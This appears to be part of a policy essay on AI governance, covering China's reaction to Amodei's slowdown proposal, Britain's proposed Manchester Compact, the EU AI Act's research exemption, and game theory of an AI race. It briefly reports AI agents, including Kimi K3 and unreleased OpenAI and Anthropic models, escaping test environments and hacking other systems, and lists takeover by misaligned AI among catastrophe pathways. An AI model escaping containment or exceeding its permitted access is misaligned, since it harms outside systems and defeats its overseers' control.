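Chinese officials had good reason to distrust Amodei's September essay. He asked for China's cooperation in slowing AI, but he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He predicted that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", which Global Times quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

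An editorial in the same state-backed newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and "malicious competition" would disrupt efforts to govern AI worldwide. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). No government is likely to accept a slowdown that would leave it further behind its main rival.

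China's objection is to the terms, however, and its officials take the danger seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how their concern has grown:

- **September 2024.** A safety framework overseen by China's internet regulator warned that future AI might copy itself, obtain outside resources and seek power.
- **September 2025.** The regulator added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle.
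- **May 2026.** New guidelines told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour. Users should keep the final say over what an agent decides.
- **July 2026.** President Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control".

Chinese companies, like American ones, have problems controlling their models. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

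In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports the China scholar Matt Sheehan's view that no outlet with such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. But the essay doesn't call for slowing AI down, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

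Chinese companies are also pursuing recursive self-improvement. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies expect AI to match people but don't yet take seriously the idea that it could far surpass them. If so, they may see a need for safeguards on agents but little reason to slow the development of frontier AI.

China plans to turn some of its principles into law. Its economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng (2026) reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The government hasn't proposed embedded evaluators, but its standards let developers commission safety assessments from outsiders. The White House accord also lets companies choose who checks them, so the two countries are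 closer on this point than their rhetoric suggests.

In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy. The plan put science and technology first on its list of fields. China's leaders therefore face the same trade-off between speed and control as other governments, and so far they have tried to get both.

The United States and China have begun to cooperate on emergencies. In September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November and said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that both sides wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting gives few details.

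A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But neither government would learn from a hotline what the other was training, and both would need to know that before they agreed to slow down.

### Britain: the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His office published the announcement as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction.

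Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use of AI. The last would presumably include scientific research. The four subjects do not include a limit on the pace of AI development, though countries could decide that human oversight requires one.

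The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, so its rules could cover nearly every frontier company. But its members decide by consensus, and any of them could block a demanding rule. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI research will be fully automated the same year, so the members might still be discussing principles when Burnham's tipping point arrives.

Britain may also have to delay AI legislation. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI in the meantime.

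### The European Union: an exemption for research

European legislators tried to protect science directly. They wrote in the preamble to the EU's AI Act that it should respect the freedom of science and not undermine research. The act therefore has two exemptions:

- It doesn't apply to AI that someone develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development.
- It doesn't apply to research, testing or development on any AI before its release, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions.

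The first exemption protects a university biologist who builds a model of a cell for her own experiments. The second also protects companies, and has become controversial because frontier companies can do dangerous things with unreleased models.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). By mid-October, it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts such tests outside the law's scope, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates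 OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The companies' defenders could say that the second exemption covers testing an unreleased model. The exception for tests in real-world conditions may not help the Commission, because the act defines such a test as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that escapes from a simulation isn't taking part in such a trial.

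The Commission could reply that once an agent attacks a stranger's computers, the harm is no longer confined to research. It could also cite the preamble, under which developers of the most capable models should manage serious risks throughout a model's life. Under the Commission's guidelines, that life starts with the main training run. If any of the models involved was already on sale, the company could not easily rely on an exemption for work before release.

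The dispute matters to science because companies have used unreleased models to prove theorems and to run the tests that went wrong. A broad exemption leaves the tests unregulated, but repealing it carelessly could subject university projects to rules meant for OpenAI. Legislators could avoid both problems by limiting the exemption to smaller models. The act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, far more than most academic projects use. Companies could still do mathematics with larger unreleased models but would have to show that they could contain those models.

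### When is racing the best choice?

The usual reason for refusing to slow down is that a rival would pull ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, write that this view assumes that someone can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate every other country, that it matters a great deal which country gets that control, and that the rival is racing or soon will be.

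If all this is true and the risk of losing control is ignored, the choice looks like a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. The table gives one country's payoff for each combination of choices, using Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

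Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

A shared risk of losing control can change the game, because the loser of the race would suffer from the catastrophe too, and so would the winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their numbers only to rank the outcomes. But suppose the numbers also measured how good each outcome is, and a loss of control were worth −10 to both countries. Each country's average payoff would then be

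(1 − risk) × payoff from the first table − 10 × risk.

The next table assumes that there is no risk if both hold back.

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Payoffs if the rival holds back | Payoffs if the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Hold back 3, race 4 | Hold back 0, race 2 | Always race |
| 10% | 15% | Hold back 3, race 2.6 | Hold back −1, race 0.2 | Do the same as the rival |
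| 10% | 30% | Hold back 3, race 2.6 | Hold back −1, race −1.6 | Always hold back |

With these numbers, a country whose rival holds back should race only if the risk from racing alone is below about 7%. Much of the disagreement between governments and safety researchers may therefore be about the size of the risk.

In the middle row, as in Carlsmith's example, both sides are content to hold back if they trust each other. But they need a lot of trust, because a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is less than 25% likely to race. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* worry that distrust between the two countries could drive humanity "off a cliff".

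Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible, and that a country can influence its rival's choice through cooperation and carefully designed deterrence. In this example, however, believing there is a one-in-four chance that the rival will race is enough to justify racing.

That makes China's intentions very important. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American effort to get there first could prompt China to start racing. Zhipu's plans for self-training are some evidence against this view, although one company's ambitions aren't national policy.

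### Other dangers of a race

Loss of control is one of three dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe. Another is that the United States might race and lose, since at most one country can win.

The third danger is war. Governments can't measure each other's AI as easily as they can count missiles, so both sides might enter a conflict expecting to win. A country might also strike first if it feared, even wrongly, that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. Faster military AI would also leave leaders less time to think during a crisis, and a country falling behind might hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system during the Cold War.

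In their earlier paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- a takeover by misaligned AI
- misuse of obedient AI by whoever controls it
- a war to stop a rival from getting AGI
- a series of disruptions that together make society collapse
- a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want.

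The five dangers depend on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others. If a race gave each an independent 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 14%, twice the 7% limit in the example. Nobody knows the real figures, and some of these dangers would remain without a race.

### The fear of falling behind

Supporters of racing can reply that the first table understates how bad losing would be. Some of them fear that an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI would dominate the world permanently. If living under that government were worth −8 instead of 0, a country in the middle row should race once it saw about a 5% chance that its rival would race. Few American presidents could be 95% sure that China had no secret AI programme.

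This is the best argument against slowing down unilaterally, and many supporters of safety measures accept part of it. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

The argument is weaker if winning the race wouldn't bring lasting domination. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Other analysts expect spies to steal any breakthrough quickly. The loser could then recover, so the outcome of the race would matter less. But leaders can't test this in advance and may prefer not to rely on it.

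The game also leaves out the option of slowing down a little, which matters most in practice. Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay America by an estimated two months. If China kept its present speed, an American lead of 6 to 12 months would shrink to 4 to 10 months. The fear of falling behind is therefore a poor objection to a short waiting period, though it is a strong one to a long halt by one country.

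Scientific benefits are also a poor reason to race against another country. If Chinese researchers found a cure for a cancer first, American patients could eventually use it, and anyone can build on a published theorem. How soon a cure arrives matters much more to patients than who finds it. Someone who wants faster cures could even prefer cooperation, since a race encourages governments to keep their best models and methods secret.

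### What the public would accept

Nobody appears to have published a good poll on whether people would accept slower cures in return for safer AI. The closest polls are about speed in general.

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, surveyed 3,128 American adults. 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. But the question combined loss of control with data security, a far more familiar concern. The only drawback of caution it mentioned was slower AI development, and people might answer differently if that meant a later treatment for their mother's cancer.

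The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults has a similar weakness. The 64% who opposed building superhuman AI before it is proven safe, or at all, did not have to say how long they would wait or what they would give up. This result and Gallup's suggest that most Americans dislike the idea of unrestricted speed, but they do not show how much medical progress Americans would trade for safety.

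A more useful poll would give numbers for both the delay and the reduction in risk. Pollsters could ask, for instance, whether people would accept new cancer drugs arriving a year later if the delay cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%. They could vary the delay and the risk between groups to find out where opinion changes, and could compare the answers of seriously ill people with everyone else's.
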